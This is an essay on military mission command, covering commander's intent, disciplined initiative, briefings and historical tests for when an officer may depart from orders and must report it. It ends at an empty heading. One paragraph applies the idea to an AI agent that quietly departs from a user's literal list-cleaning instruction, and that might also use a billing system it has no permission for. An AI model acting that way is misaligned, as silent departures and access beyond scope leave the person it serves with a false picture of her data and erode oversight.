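# Mission command and the duty to report departures from orders

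## What mission command is and why it includes a duty to report

In mission command, a superior tells subordinates what result he wants and why, and lets them decide how to achieve it. Subordinates who find that their orders no longer fit the situation may do something else, as long as it serves the same purpose and they tell the superior what they changed. Mission command descends from *Auftragstaktik*, the German tradition of command by task and purpose. The U.S. Army, the German Bundeswehr and the Australian Army all teach a version of it.

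An invented case shows the problem mission command addresses. A colonel has to bring her brigade across a river at dawn. She orders a captain to occupy a certain hill overnight, so that enemy tanks cannot use the road below it to reach the crossing while the brigade is in the water. At two in the morning the captain arrives and finds that a landslide has buried the road. The tanks are coming down a farm track in the next valley that also leads to the river. He cannot reach the colonel by radio. If he occupies the hill, he will have followed his order exactly, but the tanks will get to the crossing. He instead takes his company and its anti-tank missiles to the farm track, blocks it, and sends two soldiers back on foot with a message.

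### Orders, intent and departures

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines an order as a spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from a superior to a subordinate. A mission order emphasises the result and leaves the method to the person who receives it. The manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to move against the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, break it up, and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior. Grant laid down no plan of campaign and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". In the next sentence he asked Sherman to send his plan of operation as early as he could.

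The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. In the invented case, the colonel expressed hers in the words after "so that". Those words gave the captain grounds to think the hill no longer mattered. If she had told him only to occupy the hill by four o'clock, he would have had no stated purpose to reason from.

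The captain exercised disciplined initiative. The U.S. Army defines this as the duty to follow orders and keep to the plan until they no longer suit the situation, and then to act on one's own to achieve the commander's intent, "reporting to the commander about the new situation when able to do so". Under the manual, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use initiative when their orders no longer apply.

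A departure from orders, also called a deviation, means knowingly doing something other than what a superior ordered, to serve the superior's intent. A captain who gets lost in the dark and digs in on the wrong hill has made a mistake but has not departed from orders in this sense, because he believes he is doing as he was told.

An officer disobeys when he knowingly changes an order for an end of his own. The captain would be disobeying if he found the road buried and halted in a village because his soldiers were tired, or raided a fuel depot to make his name. Those cases are clear, but disobedience is harder to identify when an officer presents his own preference as his superior's purpose. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, David Stahel's article for the Australian Army's research centre, describes higher-level German officers in the Second World War who pursued the operations they favoured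 and claimed to be following their orders "to destroy the enemy". Almost any attack fits a purpose that broad, so an officer's own claim that he served the intent cannot settle whether he did.

Refusing an unlawful order is different from departing from one that events have overtaken. Suppose the captain takes prisoners on the way to the farm track, and the colonel, back in radio contact, tells him to shoot them because they are slowing him down. He refuses because the order is unlawful. Events have not overtaken it, and obeying might even serve the colonel's purpose, since he would reach the track sooner. When he left the hill, he was judging whether his order still served its purpose, but that judgment plays no part in his refusal to shoot the prisoners. The U.S. Army requires the decisions of commanders and subordinates alike to comply with American and international law, so the commander's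 intent cannot justify an unlawful act, whether the captain was ordered to do it or thought of it himself.

### From Prussia to the U.S. Army

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 (its manual misdates the battle to 1809). Stahel, who relies here on the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider, treats those reforms only as a starting point. He places the real beginning in 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and put Albrecht von Roon in charge of reorganising the army. A cabinet order of 16 December that year told generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors, on the ground that it kept subordinates from learning independence. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander who took up the new approach, recorded a story from the officer corps about a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying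 out an order. The general told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, gave the best-known reasons for mission command. He held that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Each large engagement creates a new situation, and someone on the spot has to decide how to respond. He also thought that a commander who keeps intervening in person takes over other people's work and ends up with more tasks than he can do. The American Field Service Regulations of 1905, which the U.S. Army quotes as an early account of mission orders, advise against detailed instructions when the situation may change before an order arrives. They advise that the order should instead stress the object and leave the means open.

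Breech-loading rifles forced troops to spread out. Nelsen (1987), then a serving American major, explains in his article *Auftragstaktik* that in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71 senior commanders could therefore no longer see or control their forces in detail, and captains and lieutenants had to make decisions that had never been theirs. He writes that the results were frequently disastrous because nobody had trained them for it. Stahel gives the young officers more credit, saying that their initiative often made a decisive contribution and at times made up for their superiors' mistakes. The two accounts are compatible, and both the failures and the successes gave the army another reason to train junior leaders to decide for themselves.

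The infantry drill regulations of 1888 codified the principle that commanders should give general directions about what to do and leave subordinates free to decide how. Opponents known as the "normal-tacticians" had wanted standard procedures binding on the whole army, because they doubted that scattered units acting on their own judgment could bring enough mass and firepower to bear. The argument continued after 1888, and the army confirmed the principle in its new drill regulations of 1906 only after studying the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

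Historians disagree about how uniformly the German army then practised it. Nelsen describes a "seamless fabric" of training, character and method that gave German leaders a remarkably uniform outlook. The historian Robert Citino treats the tradition as unbroken from the seventeenth century to 1945. Stahel rejects the idea of a golden age, relying largely on Marco Sigg's study of German practice between 1869 and 1945. Sigg looked closely at three divisions of the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels, where radio and commanders who led from the front kept subordinates under tight control. At the higher levels he found commanders who used their freedom to go well beyond their orders. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5% and adherence at 95%. Sigg's three divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so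 they are weak evidence about operations such as the attack on France in 1940, but they do count against the claim of uniformity. Historians also disagree about the origin of the word *Auftragstaktik*. Nelsen believed that former German generals coined it after 1945, whereas Stahel finds it in German military publications of the 1890s. Stahel's account is more credible because it draws on specialist research that did not exist when Nelsen wrote.

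American officers had precedents in Grant's letter and the 1905 regulations, but after the Second World War some looked to Germany. According to War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), generals such as William DePuy and Donn Starry took as their model the way German forces had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. The 1982 and 1986 editions of FM 100-5, the Army's main operations manual, emphasised mission orders. Nelsen thought this captured only one part of the German approach, which also depended on how officers chose, taught and criticised their juniors. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, recount that the 1993 edition defined commander's intent and required every soldier to know the intent of the commanders two levels up. They write that the term "mission command"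 entered Army doctrine in 2003, when *FM 6-0* made it the Army's concept of command and control.

The U.S. Army published the first edition of ADP 6-0, *Mission Command*, on 17 May 2012. By then the Army was using the term for a philosophy of command, a staff function and the computer systems that supported it. In *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the Army's announcement of the next edition, Stenson and Crisco (2019) call the result an unforeseen ambiguity. The edition of 31 July 2019 therefore brought back "command and control" as the general name for exercising authority over forces, and kept "mission command" for the Army's approach to it. The 2019 edition lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

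That edition still appears to be in force in December 2026. In an article published on 22 October 2026, Berntsen and colleagues cite ADP 6-0 as the text that codifies the Army's philosophy and list the same seven principles, and no successor has come to light. A journal article is indirect evidence, though, and the Army's official list of publications would be the authority.

### Why freedom to depart requires a report

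The 2019 change of vocabulary matters for reporting because it makes mission command one approach to command and control. A commander who lets subordinates choose their methods therefore keeps the job of control, and the U.S. Army counts collecting information as part of that job. The manual also allows her to delegate authority but never responsibility, so the colonel answers for what happens on the farm track whether or not she knows that anyone is there.

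The captain inferred that the hill mattered only because of the road. Perhaps the colonel also wanted it for an artillery observer, and left that out because the order was already long enough. An intent is brief, so subordinates fill the gaps by inference. The captain could not have discovered this error by studying the ground more carefully, because only the colonel knew the missing fact. Once his two soldiers bring her the message, she can send another platoon to the hill or tell him to split his company.

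The report is just as necessary for the other units, even if the captain understood his commander's intent perfectly. A neighbouring company may be relying on him to cover its flank from the hill. The brigade's mortars may have orders to shell the farm track at five o'clock because no friendly troops should be on it. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of "desynchronizing the overall operation", and notes that a commander who knows their intentions can work out the implications for the whole force and start supporting actions. If she doesn't know, a sound decision by one captain can get people killed. The report therefore has to reach the others affected by the change as well as the superior.

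An unreported departure also affects the plan itself. The colonel's map still shows the company on the hill, and she will base her next order on that position. J.F.C. Fuller, the British general and theorist whom the manual quotes on this, warned that when headquarters and the front lose touch, two battles take place, "a mythical headquarters battle and an actual front-line one". Every unreported departure widens the gap between the two, and the officers at headquarters can't notice it because the last information they have is their own order.

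The duty to report does not oblige the captain to wait for an answer. If he had waited by the buried road until his messengers returned, the tanks would have been at the river. Armies differ over when a subordinate must ask first. Under the old German rule, as Nelsen describes it, a subordinate who wanted to change or abandon a task needed prior approval if he could get it. Otherwise he took full responsibility and had to justify himself to his superior later. Between the wars, German officers argued in their military journals over whether radio had removed much of the need for independence. Faster communication does reduce that need, because when a message takes seconds, a subordinate has little excuse for acting without asking and none for not reporting.

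The same structure appears when a person hands work to an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as file editors, databases and email to act over many steps with little supervision. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. War on the Rocks treats AI as an aid to the human commander, but here the AI is the subordinate. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to delete every customer without an email address from a list. The agent finds that two hundred of them are regular buyers who order by telephone, infers that the owner does not want to lose them, and keeps them. This departs from the literal instruction to serve an inferred purpose. It may be right, but it would be wrong if the owner keeps the telephone customers in another file and needs this list for a mailing program that fails on blank addresses. Unless the agent tells her, she will load the list believing it contains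 what she asked for. The agent also works within an authorised scope, meaning the actions, systems and resources it has permission to use for the task. Editing the list is within that scope. Looking up the missing addresses in the shop's billing system without permission to use it would be outside the scope, even if the addresses served the owner's purpose.

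## Stating the intent and checking that it is understood

The captain who left his assigned hill for a farm track was relying on what he thought his colonel wanted. If a superior words her purpose badly or a subordinate misreads it, the subordinate can depart from his orders in good faith and do the wrong thing. The U.S. Army tries to prevent this with rules about what a commander's intent should contain and with briefings in which subordinates tell the commander what they have understood. An experiment from the 1990s suggests that a good deal of misunderstanding remains despite these measures.

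### The parts of an intent statement

The rules refer to levels of command. Several platoons make up a company, which a captain leads. Several companies make up a battalion, several battalions a brigade, and several brigades a division.

According to a U.S. Army manual, an intent statement may include the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state, in whatever format suits the commander. Commanders should write it themselves and deliver it face to face when they can, so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. The manual quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who said that he never wrote an operation order himself during the Second World War but always drafted the paragraph stating his intention.

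The purpose should go a step beyond the reason given in the mission. If a company's mission is to secure a bridge so that the brigade can cross a river, the intent should explain why the brigade has to be on the other side. This connects the operation to what the next commander up is trying to do. If the bridge is gone, the captain can then look for another way to get the brigade there in time.

Key tasks are the significant things the whole force must do to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of terrain or having a certain effect on the enemy. They don't assign work to a particular unit, although a subordinate may realise from them that he has a job nobody listed. The Army asks commanders to give a purpose for each one, because subordinates turn to the key tasks when the plan no longer fits the situation.

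The commander may describe the end state by saying where her force should stand in relation to the enemy, the ground and the civilian population.

The commander has to state all this in a brief paragraph, and the Army regards anything longer as probably too long. Soldiers two levels down, which for a battalion commander means those in the platoons, should clearly understand the intent and easily remember it without an order in front of them. If the captain is killed on the way to the bridge, a lieutenant who remembers the battalion commander's purpose can carry on. Each intent must also fit within that of the commander two levels up, so the battalion commander's must agree with the division commander's.

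Commanders' statements of intent often run longer than a brief paragraph. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 of them for a 1993 paper. The shortest had 21 words and the longest 484, and most had between 76 and 200. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer describes company commanders at an Army training centre whose intent statements were so long that they blurred into the concept of operations, the outline of how the units will fight together. He blames this habit for missions that fell short. His evidence comes from trainers' observations during exercises, so it is hard to separate the effect of long statements from the effects of an inexperienced commander's other faults.

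The content of an intent statement matters more than its length. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who studied how commanders communicate intent, reprinted a long statement by a brigade commander at the National Training Center in California. The commander, who took pride in writing clear intent statements, began with a purpose, protecting the rear of the larger force, but used most of the paragraph to tell each battalion which hill to take and how to fight. A battalion commander who failed at one of those tasks would also have failed to achieve the intent. When one of the battalion commanders later asked what his mission really was, the brigade commander lost patience and told him which problem to deal with, adding that otherwise another unit would not get through. Shattuck thought this irritated answer was arguably the clearer statement of intent, and he was right, because it gave both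 a task and a reason that would have remained useful if the task had become impossible.

### What an order leaves out

The intent is one part of an order. American orders have five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and medical care), and command and signal (who is in charge and how units communicate). Mission orders use the same format. The U.S. Army describes them as a technique for writing orders that gives subordinates as much freedom as possible.

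In an order, the commander names only the essential tasks and leaves out anything that the unit's standing procedures cover or that everyone in the force knows. She states who does what, when and where, and emphasizes why, but does not prescribe the method. She adds only the instructions needed to keep units from getting in each other's way.

How much coordination that minimum involves depends on the operation. In an air assault, where helicopters carry infantry to a landing zone, the pilots, artillery and infantry all use the same airspace within a few minutes of each other. A helicopter that arrives five minutes early could fly into shells its own side is firing to clear the landing zone, so pilots cannot choose their own timing. Once the infantry are on the ground, their plan needs less detail. The Army also counts river crossings and the breaching of obstacles as tightly controlled operations.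 The duty of disciplined initiative still applies in all of them. The pursuit of a retreating enemy, according to the Army, offers many more openings for initiative, which a commander can waste by synchronising too much.

Moshe Dayan, the Israeli general, left too much out of his orders in the Sinai campaign of 1956. He told a unit commander to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours and not to ask for more men, arms or vehicles. His orders left him almost no way to influence the battle, and at one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan concluded that his army had lacked strong control. His brigade commanders knew what he wanted, but each had so much independence that they failed to coordinate their movements.

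The Army gives similar advice about the maps that go with an order. They should show checkpoints and phase lines, which are lines on the ground that units use to report their progress, without restricting subordinates too tightly. These marks help when a unit has to deviate, because a captain can radio that he is moving to checkpoint 4 and everyone with the map knows where he will be.

### A worked order

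Suppose a battalion commander has to open a river crossing for his brigade, which is advancing from the south. He gives his three companies this order:

> Situation: About thirty enemy soldiers guard the road bridge at Arlen from the north bank. Enemy tanks are several hours' drive to the north.
>
> Mission: Company B secures the bridge at Arlen by 06:00 so that the brigade can cross the river.
>
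> Execution: Company A occupies the hill south-east of the bridge by 05:00 to cover Company B with fire. Company C waits at the quarry, ready to reinforce either company. Our artillery stops firing on the bridge and its approaches at 05:30. The brigade's first tanks arrive at 06:30.
>
> Sustainment: Ambulances and spare ammunition are at the quarry.
>
> Command and signal: I will be with Company A. The captain of Company A takes over if I am hit. All companies use the battalion radio channel.

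The commander doesn't tell Company B which road to take or how to attack, but he does fix the artillery's stopping time, because a mistake there would kill his own soldiers. His intent, which belongs at the start of the execution paragraph, is still missing. He might write this:

> I want Company B to take the bridge in a fast assault along the main road while Company A fires in support from the hill. Company B then clears the north bank and defends the bridge. At the end we hold the bridge intact and have destroyed the enemy guard.

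At 05:40 Company B reaches the river and finds that the enemy has blown up the bridge. Everything the commander wanted concerned that bridge, so the captain learns from the statement only that he can no longer succeed. He still has the reason in the mission paragraph and knows that the brigade needs to cross. But he can't tell whether a ford four kilometres upstream would be of any use, or whether the brigade could wait until the afternoon for engineers to build a new bridge. The commander could instead have written this:

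> The brigade has to reach the rail junction at Holm by noon, before enemy tanks can block the road. To get there, its tanks need a place to cross the river, and we must keep the enemy from firing on that place while they cross. When we are done, the brigade's tanks should be on the north bank with the road to Holm open. Crossing early matters more to me than using this particular bridge.

The captain can now answer both questions. Another crossing would do, and an afternoon crossing would be too late. He still has to decide whether to set off for the ford at once or call the battalion first. The second statement is a little longer than the first, but it contains no instructions on how a company should fight. The captain still can't know from it whether the division has promised the ford to another brigade.

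The commander could also have stated his intent too generally. If he had written only that he wanted to defeat the enemy north of the river, the captain could have justified almost any attack, as some German generals did by citing orders to destroy the enemy.

### The confirmation brief and the backbrief

A commander who has written a good statement of intent still doesn't know how his captains understood it. The U.S. Army manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014, replaced in 2022) describes two ways to find out. In a confirmation brief, subordinates report back to the commander immediately after receiving the order. After they have had time to complete a plan, they give a backbrief, in which they explain how they intend to accomplish the mission.

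In the confirmation brief, the captain of Company B might say that he is to secure the bridge by 06:00 so that the enemy can't use it. He has the task and the time right but the purpose wrong, and a company trying to deny the enemy a bridge may well blow it up. The commander hears the mistake within a minute and corrects it before the captain starts planning.

Suppose the captain repeats the purpose perfectly and goes away to plan. In the backbrief he describes his planned actions to the commander, ending when his soldiers reach the north bank. His plan includes no search of the bridge for explosives, because he took "secure" to mean "capture". The confirmation brief could not have revealed this misunderstanding, since he and the commander were using the same word.

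Backbriefs also reveal gaps and conflicts between subordinates' plans. Because the leaders review their tasks one after another, the commander may hear the captains of Companies A and B each assume that the other is watching the road from the east. Some of the faults will be in the commander's own order. If all three captains plan to use the same narrow lane because his order left them no other, he has to change the order. The Army tells commanders to use backbriefs to find problems in their concept of operations as well as to clarify their intent.

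The U.S. Marine Corps distinguishes the confirmation brief from the backbrief differently than the Army does. Marine Corps University's *8-22 Confirmation Brief* explains that subordinate commanders give the confirmation brief late, after the briefings and drills that hand over the finished plan, so that the senior commander gets last-minute feedback. By then the subordinates have plans of their own, and Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* lists the commander's chance to spot discrepancies between those plans and his as a benefit. A Marine confirmation brief therefore does much of what an Army backbrief does. Because it comes so late, however, a captain who misheard the purpose may already have spent hours planning the wrong operation.

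The backbrief needs fewer resources than any other form of rehearsal, and when time is short it is often the only one available. But it reveals fewer problems than rehearsals in which soldiers physically act out the plan, as *Types of Rehearsals*, part of a 1991 Army lessons-learned report, warned. At the Army's combat training centres, 38% of task forces used no other form of rehearsal.

In both briefings, the captain describes only what he will do if events go roughly as expected. Even if he repeated his task correctly and presented a sound plan, the commander would still not know what the captain would do if he found that the bridge had fallen into the river. The commander can ask him, but neither briefing requires it.

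### How often subordinates infer the intent correctly

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, describe the same problem in military command, air traffic control and the control rooms of nuclear power plants. In each, a distant supervisor gives plans to people on the spot. The plans turn out not to cover local conditions, so those people have to adapt them according to what they think the supervisor wants.

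Shattuck measured how well this works in the Army for his 1995 dissertation at Ohio State University, and he returned to the results in later articles. He recruited four active-duty battalions: two armoured, one of mechanised infantry and one of ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and his staff had a week to write a battalion order that included an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew that the study was about intent, but the company commanders believed it was an ordinary planning exercise.

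Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion, both describing departures from the plan. In the first, something blocked a company from its own task, but it could still help achieve what the battalion commander wanted, like Company B at the ruined bridge. In the second, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck thought the battalion commanders' statements gave enough information to guide a decision in both cases. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do, and they separately said what they would do. The battalion commander then compared their answers with his own.

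Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck thought this too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right action by luck. In three others, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's but was accepted because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches (34%).

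The lucky matches should be excluded, because a captain who misreads the situation and happens to choose well has not shown that he understood the intent. The other three are harder to exclude. Mission command leaves the method to the subordinate, and a commander is a good judge of whether a different action serves his purpose. Excluding only the lucky matches leaves 14, or 44%. On any of these counts, at least 15 of the 32 answers were not what the battalion commander wanted, even though the company commanders had read his intent, planned for a week and briefed him on the result.

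Company commanders who matched their battalion commander's intent tended to begin by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred explicitly to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent, but they made other mistakes too. One wanted to move his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it from the side on the way. Some refused to act without more information. Others kept to their assigned mission although an unexpected event nearby had put the larger operation at risk. Some battalion and company commanders disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. A better-worded intent would not have prevented most of these mistakes. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months,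 and Shattuck found no sign that longer service produced better matches.

If the 32 answers were independent, the true rate behind the 53% could lie between about 36% and 69%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each captain gave two answers and groups of four captains served under the same commander. With only sixteen captains, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from longer service. No group worked without an intent statement, so the experiment can't show how much the statements helped. Answers were judged against the battalion commander's own preference, and a captain who disagreed with it may sometimes have had the better idea. The exercise took place in garrison, with no enemy and little of the fatigue and fear of battle. Combat would probably make interpretation harder, although a captain with a working radio could ask for clarification. The experiment is good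 evidence that misreadings were common in these battalions, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for the whole Army, especially thirty years later.

Shattuck did not vary the wording of the intent, but a later experiment did. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* reports a simulated law enforcement task in which the mission changed unexpectedly. Participants ranked possible courses of action, and the researchers measured agreement by how closely the subordinates' rankings correlated with the commander's. Agreement was higher when the intent statement set out the values by which to prioritise actions than when it prescribed which actions to prefer. The battalion commander's last sentence at Arlen, that an early crossing mattered more to him than that bridge, states a priority of this kind. Agreeing on rankings in a simulation is easier than making a sound decision in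 the field, but the study is direct evidence for preferring the second of his two statements to the first.

Shattuck turned his method into a training exercise that a battalion can run with a video camera and a television. The battalion's second-in-command writes three to five reports in which the plan has failed, or has succeeded unexpectedly, while the commander's intent still holds. He films the commander reasoning aloud about what he would expect each company commander to do, and then films the company commanders responding to the same reports. They watch the recordings together, and the second-in-command points out where their reasoning diverged, including cases where they chose the same action for different reasons.

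## Deciding whether to depart from an order

With the bridge at Arlen destroyed, the captain of Company B had to choose between leaving at once for the ford, which the division might have promised to another brigade, and calling the battalion first. Armies have written tests for officers in this position for more than a century. The tests largely agree on what an officer should do when he knows his order is out of date and cannot reach his superior, but they conflict on what he should do when he is unsure.

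### The British test of 1909

The British Army set out an unusually explicit test in the War Office's *Field Service Regulations Part I* (1909), its manual on operations. It accepted that unexpected local circumstances could make an order unsuitable or impracticable, however carefully the commander had framed it. An officer in that position had to answer four questions in order:

1. Is the officer who gave the order present? If he is, the subordinate may not depart from it, in letter or in spirit.
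2. If he is absent, is there time to report to him and wait for a reply without losing an opportunity or endangering the command? If there is, the subordinate must report and wait.
3. If there is no time, does the case for departing rest on a fact that the superior could not have known?
4. Is the subordinate satisfied in conscience that he is doing what his superior would order if he were there?

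An officer who reached the end of the list and answered yes to the last two questions was justified in departing from his orders. He then had to inform his superior and any neighbouring commanders whom the change was likely to affect. The War Office also held an officer responsible for any failure that followed if he kept to the letter of his orders in his superior's absence when circumstances clearly demanded a departure.

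At Arlen the battalion commander is absent, on the hill with Company A. If he answers his radio within a few minutes, the captain has to ask him, because little is lost by waiting. If the radio is dead, the captain can go on to the other questions. The commander didn't know about the destroyed bridge when he gave his order, and his statement of intent gives the captain good grounds to think he would now order a move to the ford.

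A subordinate who merely has a better idea does not meet the requirement of a new fact. A captain who believes his commander chose the wrong bridge may be right, but he has no grounds to depart from the order if the commander knew everything the captain knows when he chose it.

A British officer in 1909 had less help than the captain in guessing what his superior would want. The War Office told commanders to summarise their intention but seldom to give reasons for an order. If a commander did give reasons and they no longer held, the recipient was to act on his own judgment. An officer who had not been told the reasons could not easily tell when they no longer held.

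### What has to have changed

Under *Truppenführung*, the German army's command manual of 1933, an officer bases his decision on his mission and the situation. If events have made the mission obsolete, he makes a new decision that accounts for them. He must act within the framework of the whole operation, report the change and take sole responsibility for the results. Sonnenberger (2013) translates the rule in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, a German lieutenant colonel's thesis.

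The Bundeswehr, today's German armed forces, has turned this into the concept of a fundamental change in the situation. According to Sonnenberger, such a change has occurred when the preconditions of the mission no longer exist. The concept applies only if the officer also has to act quickly and cannot obtain or wait for his superior's decision. Even then, the superior's intent remains the basis for his actions.

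The U.S. Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942) gives a narrower version of the German rule, under which an officer could change his mission only when he found it impossible to carry out. The difference matters for the captain in the first section, who found that a landslide had buried the road below his assigned hill. He could still have occupied the hill, so under the American account he would have had to stay there while the tanks drove down the farm track. Under *Truppenführung* he could leave, because the landslide had made the mission obsolete. The German text is better evidence of the rule than an enemy's wartime summary, and its version is also more sensible, since an order can become pointless long before it becomes impossible to carry out.

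The U.S. Army recognizes the widest range of reasons to depart from an order. Subordinates may find their orders unsuitable because the enemy has done something unforeseen, because a more serious threat has appeared, or because a "golden opportunity" offers a better chance of success than the original plan. In the last case, the order may still be possible and useful. Suppose Company B takes the bridge at Arlen early and intact, and the captain sees that the road to the rail junction at Holm is empty. The American rule gives him a reason to consider moving on, but the German concept gives him much less reason because the preconditions of his mission still hold.

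Sonnenberger thinks German officers may sometimes go beyond the commander's intent itself, either because an opportunity exceeds anything the commander had imagined or because fighting on would cause losses out of all proportion to the result. He calls this a logical extension of the German concept but acknowledges that no manual contains it. It is much harder to defend in American terms, because the U.S. Army makes the commander's intent the limit of initiative. An officer who goes beyond the intent also loses the main evidence that he is acting for his superior rather than for himself.

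When a superior has already refused permission to depart from an order, it matters more what has changed since. In December 1941 Lieutenant General Hans Graf von Sponeck was defending the eastern end of the Crimea against Soviet landings. On the 26th and again on the 28th he asked his army commander, General Erich von Manstein, for permission to withdraw to the isthmus behind him. Manstein refused both times. On the 29th the Soviets landed four more divisions at Feodosia and threatened to cut Sponeck off. He told Manstein that he was withdrawing, and did so. Withdrawing on the 28th would simply have overridden Manstein's refusal, but Manstein had not known about the landing at Feodosia when he refused. Sponeck's defence lawyer later argued along these lines, asking what the situation had been when Manstein refused, how it had changed, and whether Sponeck could assume that his decision fitted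 his commander's general idea.

### What the superior would have ordered

German officers learn a version of the British question about what the superior would order. In *Are OBL and Mission Command the same thing?*, Plischke (2016) compares the German army with the Norwegian one, which abbreviates mission command as OBL. He reports that German trainees ask themselves what they can contribute so that their superior achieves his intent, and whether he would have given them the order if he had known what they know now. At Arlen, the captain can see at once that nobody would order him to secure a collapsed bridge, but he still has to work out what he can do to help achieve his superior's intent.

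Judging what a superior would want takes practice. Plischke cites 22 surviving map exercises from the 1930s, in which officers solved tactical problems on paper. In 18 of them, participants at some point had to check whether their order still made sense and, if not, say what order they would give themselves. The Bundeswehr still builds fundamental changes of situation into its courses. It also trains each leader at least one level above his post, because a captain who has never planned a battalion's battle will struggle to guess what a battalion commander would want.

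To answer the trainees' question, the captain has to combine his own knowledge with his superior's, but he can't allow for a message from division about the ford if he has never heard of it. A reply from the battalion would therefore give him information as well as permission.

The U.S. Army has subordinates consider both the higher commander's intent and the risk of desynchronising the operation. An officer can serve the intent and still do too much damage to the plan. In August 1870 General Karl von Steinmetz's Prussian First Army was supposed to strike the French flank while the Second Army held the French in place. Steinmetz instead advanced straight at the French at Spicheren. His troops blocked roads reserved for the Second Army and separated its main body from its leading units. He was attacking the enemy his superiors wanted to defeat, but according to Sonnenberger he ruined their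 plan to encircle the French near the border.

The U.S. Army also distinguishes accepting a risk from gambling, which means risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. If the captain has seen the division's traffic plan but thinks it may have changed, he is taking a risk. He is closer to gambling if he has no idea who is using the ford.

### Whether there is time to ask

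The U.S. Army treats urgency as the main consideration. If time permits, subordinates try to tell their commander about the new situation and recommend a course of action. If they can't reach him, or have only a short time to seize an opportunity, they must depart from their orders. The British rule of 1909 was stricter for an officer who had time, because he had to send the message and then wait for the reply.

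By 1916 the German colonel Fritz von Lossberg had found that a message between the front line and a division headquarters took eight to ten hours in battle, so a question and its answer could take most of a day. The army adapted by authorizing front-line battalion commanders to withdraw from their outposts and to counterattack on their own initiative. A battalion commander could then fall back without departing from his orders.

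Waiting can do harm even when messages travel faster. At the battle of Königgrätz in July 1866, General von Bonin's Prussian corps had permission from the royal headquarters to advance before orders came from his direct superior, but he waited for them. The orders arrived between 7:15 and 7:45 a.m., and his leading troops set off at 9:30 and reached the fighting at 4:30 p.m. General Constantin von Alvensleben marched his Guards division towards the sound of the guns without waiting, and around noon he relieved Prussian units that were close to defeat. Sonnenberger, who mentions that Alvensleben was his ancestor, blames Bonin's hesitancy for a delay of more than three hours. Because Bonin already had permission to advance, the case is better evidence of the harm waiting can do than of when an officer should depart from an order.

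A subordinate can also make himself hard to reach. Plischke recounts that during the invasion of France in 1940, Erwin Rommel ignored one order to halt and did not answer his radio when Hitler sent another. Heinz Guderian, commanding an armoured corps, used a cable link to his command post so that German signals intelligence would not discover how far he had advanced. Manstein suspected that Sponeck had broken his radio link on purpose, but Sponeck's operations officer blamed the weather, poor equipment and the loss of a telephone exchange. An officer who deliberately avoids contact had time to consult his superior, so under the British rule he may not depart from his order.

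Under both the British rule and the Bundeswehr's, an officer who knows the ground better than his superior must still ask before departing from an order if he can wait for the answer. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two tank trucks near Kunduz. Plischke puts the number of civilian dead at 94. When investigators asked why he had not consulted the operations command in Potsdam, Klein replied, "Who would have had a better insight into the situation than me?" Klein was not departing from an order, but a subordinate who wants to do so could give the same reason for not asking.

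The table compares the tests. The column for the Bundeswehr follows the descriptions by Sonnenberger and Plischke.

| | War Office, 1909 | *Truppenführung*, 1933 | Bundeswehr, 2013–16 | U.S. Army, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must have changed | There is a fact the superior could not have known | Events have made the mission obsolete | The preconditions of the mission no longer exist | The enemy, a threat or an opportunity has made the orders unsuitable |
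| Asking first | Required if there is time for a reply | Under the German rule Nelsen describes, required if possible | Required unless the officer must act fast and cannot get or await a decision | Attempted if time permits |
| Checking the choice | Would my superior order this if he were here? | Does it fit the whole operation? | Would he have given this order if he knew what I know? What can I contribute to his intent? | Does it further the intent? Do the benefits outweigh the risk of desynchronising the operation? |
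| In doubt | No departure unless satisfied that the superior would order it | Inaction is worse than a mistaken choice of means | "Better a wrong decision than no decision at all!" (a soldiers' proverb) | Act, if it is possible within the intent |
| Responsibility | Subordinate assumes it for departing, and for failure if he wrongly keeps to the letter | Subordinate alone, for the results | Subordinate, for the deviation | Subordinate accountable, commander still responsible |

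### What to do when in doubt

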